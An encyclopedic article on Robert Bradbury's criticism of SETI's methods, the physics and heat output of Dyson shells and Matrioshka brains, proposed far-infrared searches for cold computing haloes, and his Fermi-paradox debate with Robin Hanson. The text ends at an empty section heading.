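# Robert Bradbury on SETI, the Fermi paradox and detecting Matrioshka brains

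## Dyson shells and Bradbury's criticism of how SETI looked for them

Robert Bradbury (1956–2011) was an American computer scientist and futurist who argued that technological civilizations soon take their planets apart and turn them into computers that surround their star. He called such an object a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls, because it would consist of nested shells of orbiting computers, each running on heat from the shell inside it. Very little visible light would escape, so astronomers would have to look for the object's heat, and Bradbury complained for years that hardly anyone searched this way.

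The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has mostly been a search for messages. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested listening for radio signals. The astronomer Frank Drake began listening the following year, and others later added searches for laser flashes. These searches can succeed only if someone is transmitting. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for signs of energy use instead. He reasoned that a growing civilization will eventually want all of its star's light and will surround the star with orbiting structures to collect it. Such a swarm is a Dyson shell, though search papers usually call it a Dyson sphere. Machines turn the energy they use into heat, which they must shed to avoid growing ever hotter. A shell that absorbs a star's whole output therefore emits about the same power as waste heat, mostly in the form of infrared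 light. An astronomer would see a shell with gaps as a star with an infrared excess, meaning more infrared light than the star alone should emit, and a complete shell as an infrared source with no visible star.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilizations by how much power they use. A Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization uses that of its galaxy. Both should be easy to notice, which makes the older Fermi paradox more puzzling. The astronomer Milan Ćirković noted in *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context* (2006) that self-copying probes could reach every planetary system in the Milky Way in a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's age, yet nobody has seen any sign of them. Bradbury's answer was that advanced civilizations stay at home and become hard to see.

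Bradbury never put his case into one finished work. It grew out of online discussions in late 1997 of "Jupiter brains", or planet-sized computers, and Bradbury (1999) recalled in *Re: seti@home is SORTA WORKING* that the puzzle of dark matter had set him thinking. The main text is a manuscript, "Matrioshka Brains", which he began in July 1999 and last changed in 2004. It never went through peer review, and the astronomer Jason Wright (2020) classes it as gray literature in *Dyson Spheres*, a review of the subject. Bradbury also wrote a conference paper in 2001, a 2006 article with Ćirković in *New Astronomy* on the apparent failure of SETI, a chapter in the 2008 anthology *Year Million*, and a 2011 article with Ćirković and the futurist George Dvorsky. He criticized SETI most bluntly in his posts to the Extropians mailing list, whose members argued about nanotechnology and the far future.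 The posts are quick and opinionated, and he sometimes took back in one what he had written in another.

### How a swarm turned into a ball

In August 1999 Bradbury wrote a short account of how, in his view, the idea of Dyson shells had gone wrong. He wrote it for a contact at National Public Radio and shared it with the list as *HISTORY: Dyson Shells* (1999). It starts from Dyson's paper in *Science*, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). Dyson took the Solar System as the model for other planetary systems and Jupiter as the source of building material. According to *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023), he calculated that Jupiter's mass would make a shell 2 to 3 metres thick, or 200 grams per square centimetre, at about 1 AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Those figures fit a shell about twice as far out; at 1 AU, Jupiter's mass would come to nearly 700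 grams per square centimetre. People could live on such a shell. At 200 to 300 K it would glow most brightly at wavelengths around 10 microns, and Dyson wanted astronomers to search the sky for points of light at those wavelengths.

Within weeks a popular science magazine had described the structure as a hollow ball. Bradbury blamed this report for the solid sphere of later science fiction, including *Star Trek*, and stressed that Dyson had carefully avoided the word "sphere". The magazine was probably not the only cause, since Wright traces the first use of "Dyson sphere" in the literature to a scientist, Kardashev, in 1964. In *Re: Dyson shell redux* (March 2001), Bradbury shifted some of the blame to Dyson, whose paper he now called poorly written and open to misreading from the start. He had also asked Dyson whether the idea came from Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of spaceflight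 who had imagined cities in space. Dyson replied that he first received Tsiolkovsky's writings in the early 1960s, after the paper was published.

Physicists who read about a ball objected that it could not work, and they were correct about a rigid one. Wright explains why. If a star is off-centre inside a hollow sphere, each kilogram of the near wall attracts it more strongly, but a narrow cone drawn from the star takes in less of the near wall than of the far one. The force falls with the square of the distance while the area inside the cone grows with the square, so the two sides cancel exactly. Star and sphere therefore exert no net force on each other wherever the star sits, and nothing keeps the sphere centred. A small push sends it drifting until it meets the star, unless engines hold it in place. A dent or a thick patch makes the sphere less stable, because the star pulls the uneven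 part more strongly the closer it gets. The pressure of starlight cannot centre the sphere either, since it also adds up to zero over any surface that completely encloses the star. The wall would also buckle.

Dyson answered the letters in *Science* the same year. He agreed that a solid shell or ring was mechanically impossible and explained that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. He added that the infrared glow would be the same however the builders arranged the objects, and that finding such a glow would not by itself prove intelligence. Bradbury doubted that the Russian authors who later published further disproofs of the solid shell had seen this reply.

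Bradbury did not entirely reject the solid sphere either. He pointed out that radiation could hold up a sufficiently light sphere against the star's gravity, and that two science fiction novelists had worked out how to support a heavier one with streams of momentum. By Wright's argument, even a supported sphere would drift, which Bradbury mentioned only as "certain navigational problems". His case for Matrioshka brains does not depend on a solid sphere, because their computers orbit separately.

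### The one per cent

Bradbury thought a second misunderstanding did more harm. In the mid-1980s Michael Papagiannis, a Boston University astronomer prominent in SETI, repeated that a solid sphere was impossible but accepted that a civilization could still put many separate structures into orbit. He wrote that these would intercept only about 1% of the star's light, so the star would look normal apart from a small infrared excess.

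Bradbury looked up the passage and found no calculation behind the number. In *Dyson shells are possible* (1999) he tried to reconstruct it. He concluded that the figure made sense only if the builders used their material for small planets with their own gravity, or for space colonies of the kind the physicist Gerard O'Neill designed in the 1970s. Both are homes for people, and both use a lot of mass for each square metre of light-collecting area. Bradbury thought that Papagiannis had underestimated the available mass. More importantly, he saw no reason the structures needed gravity. Engineers might alter human bodies to live without it, or the civilization might consist of computers, which need neither weight nor air. The same material could then cover a far larger area. Bradbury reported that the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas had redone the calculation and agreed that the swarm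 could enclose the star completely.

A rough calculation supports this. Mercury, the smallest planet, would provide about 1.2 kilograms per square metre if spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 AU, as much as a sheet of aluminium just under half a millimetre thick. Whether useful computers can be that thin is an open engineering question, and a swarm in real orbits would need some overlap, but mass alone does not limit a civilization to 1%.

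Bradbury then wrongly dismissed a measurement as an assumption. The economist Robin Hanson had told the list that aliens could not be intercepting more than 1% of the light of the nearest hundred stars, at least if they re-emitted it at obvious infrared temperatures. His source was a search by the Japanese astronomers Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura, but Bradbury said the figure was an assumption taken from Papagiannis. Hanson replied that the 1% was "a measured bound", because Jugaku and Nishimura had checked whether more than 1% of each star's light was coming out in the infrared and found no star where it was. In *Re: Dyson shells are possible* (1999), Bradbury answered that their first paper cited Papagiannis for the number, so they, and Hanson after them, were building on "silly" assumptions. Hanson repeated that taking the threshold from Papagiannis did not bias the data. Bradbury conceded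 the point in a second post under the same title, two hours after the first.

Jugaku and Nishimura's findings don't depend on where they got the idea of testing for 1%. Wright reports that they went on to examine 384 nearby solar-type stars, using near-infrared measurements and data from IRAS, the satellite that made the first infrared survey of the sky in 1983. They found no good candidate. This is evidence against both half-built and thin shells around those stars, provided the shells would be warm enough for IRAS to detect.

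Bradbury's account of the consequences is also shaky. He claimed that because of Papagiannis only one astronomer, Jugaku, had "seriously" looked for Dyson shells. Amara Graps, another member of the list, replied in *Re: HISTORY: Dyson Shells* (1999) with a catalogue of earlier searches. The next day she objected to the word "seriously", since the observers had tested their premises by ordinary scientific means. Bradbury withdrew the word and admitted that he had not written a balanced review. The shortage of searches also has a more mundane explanation. Thorough surveys had to wait for IRAS, which then revealed a patchy glow of interstellar dust, the infrared cirrus, that ended hopes of quick discoveries, as Wright (2018) recounts in *Taxonomy and Jargon in SETI as an Interdisciplinary Field of Study*.

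### Searching where the stars are

Bradbury's main complaint survived the exchange with Hanson. Jugaku and Nishimura, like almost everyone else in SETI, chose their targets from lists of visible stars. A finished shell hides its star, so the star is not on those lists. A sample of 384 visible stars, however carefully measured, provides no evidence about stars that have already disappeared from view. Radio and laser searches that target nearby stars have the same gap. Bradbury made the same criticism of SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio recordings. He wrote that the project was based on the assumption that no civilization encloses its star.

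The argument holds only if shells are usually complete, and Bradbury believed they were. Unless a civilization had much less matter than the planet Mercury, he expected it to capture close to 100% of its star's light, and to do so quickly enough that astronomers would rarely see a partly built shell. If growth is slower, or if builders stop at 30%, visible stars are a good place to look and the Japanese result matters more than he thought.

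In his reply of 25 August 1999, Bradbury applied the same test to the searches in Graps's catalogue. In 1980 Witteborn had looked for infrared excess around solar-type stars that seemed too faint for their spectral type. Bradbury called the search doomed from the start, because a Dyson shell would not be found around a visible star. That is unfair to Witteborn, because a partial shell would make a star look too faint for its type. Wright notes that Zackrisson and colleagues recommended in 2015 that searches begin with such stars.

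Bradbury was less critical of the Soviet radio astronomer V. I. Slysh. According to Graps's catalogue, Slysh reasoned from the microwave background, the faint 3 K glow that fills the sky. A nearby shell cold enough to blend into that glow would make it uneven, and the absence of such unevenness rules out opaque shells brighter than the Sun within 100 parsecs (about 330 light years). Slysh's 1985 paper was also the first to interpret the IRAS survey with Dyson shells in mind. According to Wright, it showed that bright infrared sources are plentiful and that artificial ones are hard to tell from natural ones. Bradbury approved of the method but thought 100 parsecs was a short distance; the galaxy is some 30,000 parsecs across. He expected civilizations to settle far from the radiation of the galactic centre and around the smallest stars, which last longest. Their shells would be too faint there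 for Slysh's instruments to detect.

In 1987 Jill Tarter, Kardashev and Slysh used the VLA, a radio telescope array, to examine an IRAS source near the galactic centre. It turned out to be an OH/IR star, an old giant surrounded by its own dust. Bradbury criticised them for ending up looking at a star, but gave them some credit for starting from an infrared source. He also complained that IRAS observed too coarsely, and in too few wavelength bands, to give more than a rough temperature.

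### What Bradbury wanted instead

His first proposal was that astronomers should reverse their order of work, starting with bright infrared sources and then asking whether a star explains them. He suggested this at a conference to Stuart Bowyer, then acting president of the International Astronomical Union's SETI commission, and came away thinking Bowyer was closed-minded. He thought the Russians had been moving in the right direction for twenty years.

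The coldest shells might be too dim for any infrared telescope of the time, so Bradbury considered detecting them by their gravity. When a dark, heavy object passes in front of a distant star, its gravity bends the star's light and makes the star look brighter for a while. This effect, called microlensing, can reveal objects whether or not they shine. Bradbury cited an estimate from such observations of 400 billion objects in the Galaxy's outer halo, each with 0.3 to 0.5 times the mass of the Sun, and suspected that some were shells. Longer microlensing surveys have since found far too few events for a population of that size. Astronomers could also detect an opaque shell by occultation, when it blocks the light of a star behind it, but such alignments are rare and brief. Bradbury doubted that anyone would get telescope time to study "dark patches" in the sky for signs of engineering.

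Bradbury's remaining suggestion fits poorly with these arguments, because its targets are visible stars. At a conference in early 2001 he urged astronomers to look at long-period variables, stars whose brightness rises and falls over months or years. He thought some of them might be shells under construction. When a list member asked what a half-enclosed star would look like, Bradbury admitted in *Re: ASTRONOMY: Dark Matter & White Dwarfs* (2001) that it was not clear, but offered a sketch. The builders would start from a planet and send collectors ahead of it and behind it along its orbit, or inward and outward from it. As these groups passed between the star and the Earth, they would dim the star, so its visible and infrared output would vary with periods from days to years, depending on the orbits. As the collectors multiplied, more of the star's power would gradually shift from visible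 light into the infrared, and the star would seem to grow cooler. Astronomers would have to observe the same stars over many years to detect this gradual change.

Dyson had expected something similar in 1966, when he wrote of starlight flickering through "chinks in the curtain". But many such stars occur naturally. Most long-period variables are red giants that swell and shrink, and many are already cool, red and dusty, so flickering and reddening together are weak evidence of a shell. Dyson's own rule was to call nothing artificial unless it looked pathological in at least two independent kinds of observation. Wright adds that unless a shell lets almost no starlight escape, its infrared excess stands out many times more strongly than the dimming of its visible light.

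### The 2001 retrospective and Dysonian SETI

Bradbury presented his paper, "Dyson shells: A retrospective", at the third conference on optical SETI, which SPIE, the international society for optical engineering, held in San Jose in January 2001. His paper was about heat, but the conference was mainly about lasers. H. Paul Shuch (2001), in *Optical SETI Comes of Age*, said that the search for laser signals was at last entering the scientific mainstream, and Shelley Wright, Drake and colleagues (2001), in *Improved optical SETI detector*, described a three-detector instrument that would reduce false alarms. The bibliography of *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists Bradbury's paper on pages 56 to 62 of volume 4273 of the society's proceedings.

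Bradbury said the paper covered the misreadings of Dyson, the Russian disproofs and the comparison with Tsiolkovsky "in laborious detail". Jason Wright considers it a good analysis of that history and values its extensive catalogue of the literature. He says it also goes further than the posts by examining two assumptions, that a Dyson shell must be a place to live and that it must be a true sphere, and concluding that harvesting energy is purpose enough to justify a search. An astronomer can accept that conclusion without believing in Matrioshka brains, and Wright and colleagues endorsed and extended it in 2014. In December 2001, Bradbury played down the conference in *Re: nanobes*, remarking that an SPIE conference was no strong test of anyone's reputation, since the organizers had let even him speak.

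The last paper, with Ćirković and Dvorsky, appeared in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in 2011, the year Bradbury died. It gave the approach a name, "Dysonian SETI", and Wright credits the paper with the term. Ćirković had in fact proposed "Dysonian" five years earlier, and the 2011 article takes over whole passages from that chapter. He had set out the contrast like this:

| | Orthodox SETI | Dysonian SETI |
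|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Intentional messages | Artefacts and traces |
| Pictures the other side as | Biological | Postbiological |
| Period in which detection is possible | Short | Long |
| Presumes how aliens behave | Yes | No |
| Aims at communication | Yes | No |
| Interstellar travel | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Main wavelengths | Radio | Infrared |
| Way of working | Dedicated observations | Reuse of other observations |
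| Other galaxies | Left out | Included |

The row about time matters most. A civilization may transmit by radio for only a small part of its history, while a Dyson shell could outlast its builders, as the pyramids did. Ćirković cites an estimate that Earth-like planets in the habitable part of the Galaxy are on average 1.8 billion years older than the Earth, so we are unlikely to find a neighbour at our own stage. The claim to presume nothing about alien behaviour is weaker, because Dysonian SETI requires aliens to want enormous amounts of energy, even if they need not be friendly or talkative. The 2011 paper also presumes that shells will be nearer 50 K than the 300 K that would suit people, because computers work more efficiently in the cold.

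The 2011 paper is milder in tone than the posts, where Bradbury had dismissed whole searches as hopeless in 1999. It called the two approaches compatible and said astronomers should pursue both in parallel, the website Centauri Dreams reported. The term "Dysonian" partly caught on. Project Hephaistos, a search programme, used the phrase "Dysonian astroengineering" in 2015 for what it sought in more than 1,000 spiral galaxies, according to Centauri Dreams' *Project Hephaistos and the Hunt for Astroengineering* (2024). Wright prefers "artifact SETI" because he thinks Dyson's name suggests only a small part of the field. He treats the search for Dyson shells as a separate branch of artifact SETI, which he calls "waste-heat SETI".

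## How much heat a Matrioshka brain gives off, and at what temperature

In the manuscript "Matrioshka Brains", each machine in the nested layers has a collector facing the star, a computer, and a radiator facing away. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury (1999) explained that the layers radiate only outward. Each layer is cooler than the one inside it and needs more radiator area, until the outermost is barely warmer than the microwave background.

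Bradbury wanted each layer to orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, because shorter distances mean shorter delays between machines. Engineers might build the computers from titanium carbide, diamond, silicon, superconductors or other materials, each of which stops working at a different temperature. The most heat-resistant computers would go in the innermost layer.

He also expected the whole object to cool as it grew. At first it would run at about 500 to 1500 K. A larger version would run at about 70 to 300 K. Finally, the builders would mine the star itself for more material and bring the temperature below 30 K.

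### The star's whole output must leave

Adding shells does not reduce the heat a Matrioshka brain gives off. Each shell uses up some of the energy's capacity to do work but passes on all of the energy, so the second shell receives as much power as the first, at a lower temperature.

Storing the energy would not help for long. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, puts the limit of chemical storage at about one electronvolt per atom. At that limit, a mass of carbon equal to that of the planet Mercury could store about two hours of the Sun's output.

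A civilization could send energy away in another form, such as a radio beam. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright 2023) gives a formula for the ideal case. By that formula, a shell at 1 AU that beamed away as much energy as physics allows would settle near 160 K and give off less than 3% of the Sun's power as heat. A computer cannot avoid waste heat this way, because the energy it uses turns into heat inside the machine.

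The size of the outer shell therefore follows from its temperature. A surface sheds heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature T. If the star's luminosity is L and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, a complete shell that radiates outward has the radius

R = √(L / 4πσT⁴)

Halving the temperature makes the shell four times as wide. For the Sun the formula gives these values:

| Radiator temperature | Shell radius | Peak wavelength | Time for light to cross | Mercury's mass spread over the shell |
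|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 K | 0.1 AU | 2.4 microns | 2 minutes | 100 kg per m² |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 10 microns | 29 minutes | 400 g per m² |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 29 microns | 4 hours | 5 g per m² |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 97 microns | 2 days | 0.04 g per m² |

All four shells emit the same total power. The hottest lies well inside Mercury's orbit, and the coldest is more than five times as far out as Neptune. Mercury has more than enough mass for the two warmest shells but far too little for the coldest. By Garrett's figures, sunlight would blow away any film lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre that started from an ordinary circular orbit. At that density, a 30 K shell would need about two Earth masses of material, even if its computers were no heavier than the film.

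The manuscript gives "5 AU" for the stage below 30 K, but a 5 AU shell around the Sun would be at about 176 K. A "greater than" sign may have been lost in copying. Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* reports that Bradbury's shells would run from inside Mercury's orbit to outside Neptune's, which suggests that he did not consider 5 AU the outer limit. The figure might also refer to a star after mining, since a star that loses most of its mass becomes far fainter. A 5 AU shell would be at 30 K around a star with about a thousandth of the Sun's output, which is typical of a red dwarf with a tenth of the Sun's mass. Neither explanation is certain, so the temperature is a safer guide than the distance to what Bradbury had in mind.

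### What nesting gains

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the heat leaves. This Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and one-thirtieth of that at 10 K. A computer could in principle avoid giving off much of this heat by working reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results, but Wright notes that it would still have to erase its errors.

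Bradbury's nested design looks like a way to get more computing from the same starlight. To test this, number the shells outward and let shell i have temperature Tᵢ. It receives power L from the shell inside it, at temperature Tᵢ₋₁. A perfect engine can turn at most the fraction 1 − Tᵢ/Tᵢ₋₁ of that heat into useful work, which is the Carnot limit. If the shell spends all this work on erasing bits at kTᵢ ln 2 each, then the number it erases per second is

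L(1 − Tᵢ/Tᵢ₋₁) / (kTᵢ ln 2) = L(1/Tᵢ − 1/Tᵢ₋₁) / (k ln 2)

For the innermost shell, T₀ is the temperature of the star's surface. When we add up n shells, every temperature in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The total is

L(1/Tₙ − 1/T₀) / (k ln 2)

The maximum rate at which a Matrioshka brain can erase bits depends only on the star and the outermost shell. If the Sun had all four shells in the table, together they could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ bits per second. The 30 K shell would do 70% of this, the 100 K shell 20%, the 300 K shell 7.5% and the 1200 K shell 2%. Without the three inner shells, the 30 K shell could erase the same total by itself.

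Wright reaches the same result by tracking entropy. His totals are a third higher, for one shell or many, because thermal radiation carries away more entropy than the simple formula assumes. With engines that fall short of the Carnot limit, he finds that inner shells lower the total, since each extra conversion adds losses. He concludes that Matrioshka brains "are not computationally ideal".

Bradbury specified that his layers radiate outward, so his calculation ignores heat that a shell radiates back towards the star. An ordinary warm surface radiates from both sides. Wright cites optical circulators, devices that send light travelling in opposite directions along different paths, as evidence that one-way shells are physically possible, though nobody knows how to make them on this scale.

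The case for nesting shells is better when computers are far from ideal. Today's chips use vastly more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, and cooling them does little to change that. For such machines, the useful quantity is power, and nested shells can use the same power repeatedly at successively lower temperatures. A single shell can never extract useful work at more than the star's luminosity, but Wright calculates that five shells at 1000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K could reach about 3.6 times that without breaking any law of physics. Wright accepts that this gain might justify a Matrioshka brain.

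Bradbury also had practical reasons for running the shells at different temperatures. Silicon fails at temperatures that titanium carbide could survive, and he suspected that some layers would run short of particular elements, such as those in gallium arsenide. In *Reversible computing & MBrains* he argued that a range of temperatures makes the best use of everything in a planetary system. The inner shells would also give faster answers, an advantage that a count of erased bits does not measure.

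### Scarce mass or scarce energy

According to Wright, if only the outermost temperature matters and material is unlimited, the best design is one enormous, very cold shell. But the computing rate of a complete shell grows only as the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the output takes sixteen times the mass. Builders with too little material to surround the star do better to work close to it, where the light is intense. Wright therefore expects waste heat in the mid-infrared or near-infrared, or even in visible light.

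Wright adds that machines on independent orbits sometimes shade one another, and that catching the last of the light takes a great deal of material. He finds that the best swarm for ideal computing orbits at about 70% of the radius of a solid shell with the same area, and would let roughly an eighth of the starlight through. This bears on Bradbury's complaint about searching only visible stars, because the star would look about two magnitudes fainter than it should but would still appear in the catalogues.

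Bradbury moved between a small, hot design and a large, cold one. In December 1999 a correspondent pointed out that a larger brain would think more slowly because its signals had further to go. Bradbury agreed that "getting larger has diminishing returns on investment", and Wright later reached a similar conclusion by considering mass. Yet the outer layer of Bradbury's standard design was near the temperature of the microwave background. In a 2011 paper with Ćirković and Dvorsky, he favoured about 50 K, which would put a shell around the Sun at twice Neptune's distance. Nesting let him avoid choosing between the two designs, because the inner layers could work quickly while the outer ones used less energy per operation.

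*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day meeting at MIT in June 2025 about artificial minds on an astronomical scale. The participants were mainly interested in minds powered by giant black holes, but the report also covers computers around stars. It puts their likely temperature at the warmer end, from about 100 K up to the melting point of the building material, which is between 1000 and 3000 K. That range comes from Wright's work, and Wright co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support for his view.

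In their workshop report, Curtis and colleagues agree that these computers must be swarms and stress that a swarm needs constant steering. They cite the astronomer Brian Lacki's calculations that collisions could begin to wreck an uncontrolled swarm within a few orbits. Small machines might steer without fuel by using the pressure of starlight and of their own waste heat. Signals between machines around a Sun-like star would take about ten minutes. The participants thought such delays might matter more than power in determining whether a swarm acts as one mind or as a loose federation.

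### Garrett's case for the cold

In August 2026 Garrett argued for the opposite, cold end of the temperature range. He accepts Wright's scaling but doubts that mass is the main limit. A civilization that plans to last very long, he reasons, will care most about how much computing it gets from each joule, and a joule allows thirty times as much computing at 10 K as at 300 K. Refrigerators would use up much of the gain, but anything far enough from its star gets cold without them. Around the Sun, common high-temperature superconductors would need no refrigeration beyond about 9 AU, and niobium would need none beyond about 900 AU.

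Garrett expects computers to collect where objects naturally settle at temperatures of about 5 to 28 K. He calls this population a Slysh halo, after the astronomer whose 1985 search looked for cold shells. Around the Sun, it would stretch from about 100 to 3000 AU. Around a typical M dwarf, one of the small, faint stars that make up most of the Sun's neighbours, it might lie between 4 and 120 AU. These distances are shorter than those the shell formula gives, because an isolated object loses heat in every direction while a closed shell loses it only outward. The halo would catch only a tiny fraction of the starlight, so the star would look normal.

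Garrett argues that a cold radiator has to be large, so a cold Matrioshka brain is not necessarily faint. A thin panel needs about 10 square centimetres to shed one watt at 300 K, 11 square metres at 30 K and 425 square metres at 12 K. The total power stays the same but comes out at longer wavelengths.

All that area requires mass, and Garrett tries to show that enough is available. He assumes a film of 5 grams per square metre, similar to existing solar sails. A 12 K halo bright enough to detect from 10 parsecs would then need about a fifth of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Capturing an M dwarf's entire output would take about a fifth of an Earth mass, and capturing the Sun's would take 0.4 Jupiter masses, or about 130 Earth masses. That is probably more solid material than all the planets contain, because Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, so it makes sense that Bradbury put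 the coldest stage after the mining of the star.

Garrett's argument is weaker for the sparse haloes he wants to look for than for a civilization that already uses nearly all its starlight. A civilization that lets more than 99.99% of its star's light escape is not short of energy. It could move its film from the 12 K region to the 300 K region, where each square metre would receive far more light, and erase about 15,000 times as many bits per second. It would need another reason to stay in the cold, perhaps superconducting hardware or the supply of comets and small icy bodies, which are easy to take apart because their gravity is weak.

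A structure's age may matter more than either side's calculation. Garrett suggests that waste heat indicates how old a civilization is, since its machines start out warm and cool as they move outward. If demand for computing keeps growing at its present rate, he thinks a civilization could be using its star's whole output within centuries, while cold structures might last for billions of years. This sequence is close to Bradbury's three stages. If it is right, most of these objects could be cold today even though all of them began warm. But nobody knows whether builders would go on to the last stage, when each improvement takes so much more material than the one before.

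### Looking for cold computers

Past infrared searches could detect waste heat mainly between about 100 and 600 K. Garrett proposes searching at far-infrared and submillimetre wavelengths, from tens of microns to about a millimetre, where ordinary stars are very faint. Near 850 microns, a halo at 10 K that used a millionth of a Sun-like star's power would be about eighty times as bright as the star.

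Astronomers have already made many suitable observations while studying debris discs, the dusty belts left over from planet formation. Using the Herschel space telescope at 100 and 160 microns, the DEBRIS survey observed 446 nearby stars and the DUNES survey observed 133. The SONS survey observed 100 stars at 850 microns with the James Clerk Maxwell Telescope in Hawaii. Garrett estimates that these data could reveal haloes giving off about 10²⁰ watts, roughly five million times humanity's power use but less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

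The archives are less useful for finding the coldest haloes than one might expect from the number of stars they cover. An object at 10 K emits almost nothing at 100 microns, so SONS provides the best test. But SONS favoured stars already known or suspected to have discs, and dust is one of the things astronomers could most easily mistake for a halo.

Complete cold shells should be much easier to see. The Planck satellite mapped the whole sky at submillimetre wavelengths, and Garrett calculates that its catalogue should include any 10 K shell within about 2500 parsecs that has the Sun's luminosity. Such a shell could already be listed there as an ordinary cold cloud.

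Garrett therefore devotes much of the paper to telling machines from dust. Small grains radiate poorly at long wavelengths, so their light fades faster towards the millimetre range than light from solid panels would. Cold gas clouds can also be recognized by their carbon monoxide emission. A halo's temperature should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance from its star, and the halo should move across the sky with the star, unlike a dusty galaxy in the background. He does not expect any one of these tests to settle a case.

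The proposed search starts with archival data, then moves to new observations of the nearest M dwarfs, including Proxima Centauri, Barnard's Star and Wolf 359. Their 12 K regions are small enough on the sky for the Hawaiian telescope to measure in a few pointings, and Garrett thinks it could detect about 10¹⁸ watts there. Later surveys with the Simons Observatory and the Fred Young Submillimeter Telescope would cover many more stars. When Garrett wrote the paper, the reanalysis of the debris-disc surveys and the Planck catalogue was still in preparation, so neither had set a limit on how common these haloes are.

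## Bradbury's answer to the Fermi paradox and the objections to it

A cold Matrioshka brain is hard to see, so the fact that nobody has found one is weak evidence that there are none. Bradbury built his answer to the Fermi paradox on this. To the question of where everyone is, he replied in the manuscript: "Almost everywhere we look, we just have a difficult time seeing them!" The reply depends on five premises:

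1. A technological civilization needs only centuries to enclose its star in computers.
2. Accidents on a galactic scale eventually destroy every civilization that cannot foresee and prevent them. Foresight takes computing power, so the survivors are the civilizations that maximize it.
3. A second star is worth little to them, because signals between stars take years. They are in no hurry to colonize.
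4. Their machines are nearly immortal.
5. The Galaxy is old enough for all this to have happened many times.

The claims about time are the easiest to accept. If humanity's power use grew by 3% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about a thousand years, and Bradbury expected self-copying machines to grow much faster than that. Lacki (2025) estimates in *Ground to Dust* that taking the whole Earth apart would require as much energy as the Sun puts out in a few days. Ćirković also cited an estimate that the average Earth-like planet is more than a billion years older than ours. But none of this shows that civilizations would want to build a Matrioshka brain, or that they would stop at one star.

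### Hanson's questions

On 17 September 1999, Hanson asked Bradbury why aliens with such abilities would let the light of so many stars go to waste. Bradbury offered three reasons. Aliens might already be collecting 90% of the light. They might keep stars burning as factories, since hydrogen and helium make poor building materials and fusion turns them into heavier elements. They might also see too little benefit in colonizing. Hanson answered that aliens could still collect the light of a star they used as a factory, and that collecting 90% of the light would not explain why they left the other 10%.

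Two hours later Bradbury replied that there was not enough metal, which in astronomy means any element heavier than helium. A civilization has to divide its metal among light collectors, computers and communications. He estimated that the Solar System's whole supply would make a brain that ran 10 to 40 K warmer than the microwave background. To do better, the builders would have to haul material from other stars, which takes a lot of resources, or make it from energy, which is slow. He concluded that we still see stars because the Galaxy does not yet have enough metal to hide them all "optimally".

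This contradicts his claim that enclosing a star takes no more matter than Mercury contains. A shortage of metal would make the shells warmer than their builders would like, but the stars would still be enclosed. Astronomers have since found more than six thousand planets around other stars, which hold a large supply of metal that seems unused. Bradbury also compared the uncollected light to food that a full diner leaves on the plate. That might describe the last of the light escaping between the collectors around a star, but not a star with no collectors.

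Hanson also doubted that all advanced aliens would want only computing power, since almost no creature today does. Bradbury answered that natural selection, acting through accidents, would favor those that did. He added that humans who set out to colonize would lose to any Dyson shell civilization they met, because it would see them coming and could either give them a planet it did not want or wipe them out. But accidents are also a reason to spread. A civilization with machines at two stars survives the loss of one, and a civilization that keeps founding colonies will in time outnumber one that stays at home. Colonists can also build shells of their own, so they do not have to remain weak.

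Bradbury thought civilizations would stay at home mainly because of communication delays. A second star doubles the computing power, but the two halves can hardly work together because light takes more than four years to reach even the Sun's nearest neighbour, compared with minutes or hours to cross most shells. He also thought that lasers for interstellar messages would use much of the power meant for thinking, even with telescopes as wide as the Moon. Hanson suggested that some problems must be so hard that turning many stars into computers would solve them faster. Bradbury replied that few problems split into such independent pieces, and that a civilization gains more by making its components smaller than by acquiring more stars. His argument is persuasive about how a single mind would choose to grow, but much less so about a population, because an emigrant who founds a new mind at another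 star does not need to coordinate with the old one.

Hanson objected that even slow colonization is a problem when the universe is so old. Bradbury partly agreed, allowing that galaxies might go through a colonizing phase, and thought that most of ours was already developed. He suggested that the stars we see might be zoos, which aliens keep out of nostalgia, as experiments, or because evolution on a wild planet might produce something they had missed. Hanson asked whether all aliens everywhere had the same taste in zoos. Bradbury answered that their tastes might differ, but that they all have zoos. Zoos cannot explain why the brightest stars, which waste the most light, remain unenclosed. These stars burn out within a few million years, too soon for much to evolve around them, so aliens could enclose them without losing anything of value to a zoo.

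Bradbury derived a test from this picture. We see distant galaxies as they were long ago, when civilizations should have enclosed fewer of their stars, so more distant galaxies should look brighter and fuller of stars. He believed that telescopes did not yet have the resolution to check this. Better telescopes have not made the test much easier. Ten billion years ago stars were forming roughly ten times as fast as now, and young galaxies are bright because they contain many massive, short-lived stars. Astronomers therefore see the trend Bradbury predicted, but they would also see it in a universe without civilizations. To use the test, they would have to know how fast galaxies fade naturally, precisely enough to notice a little extra fading.

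### How long a swarm survives

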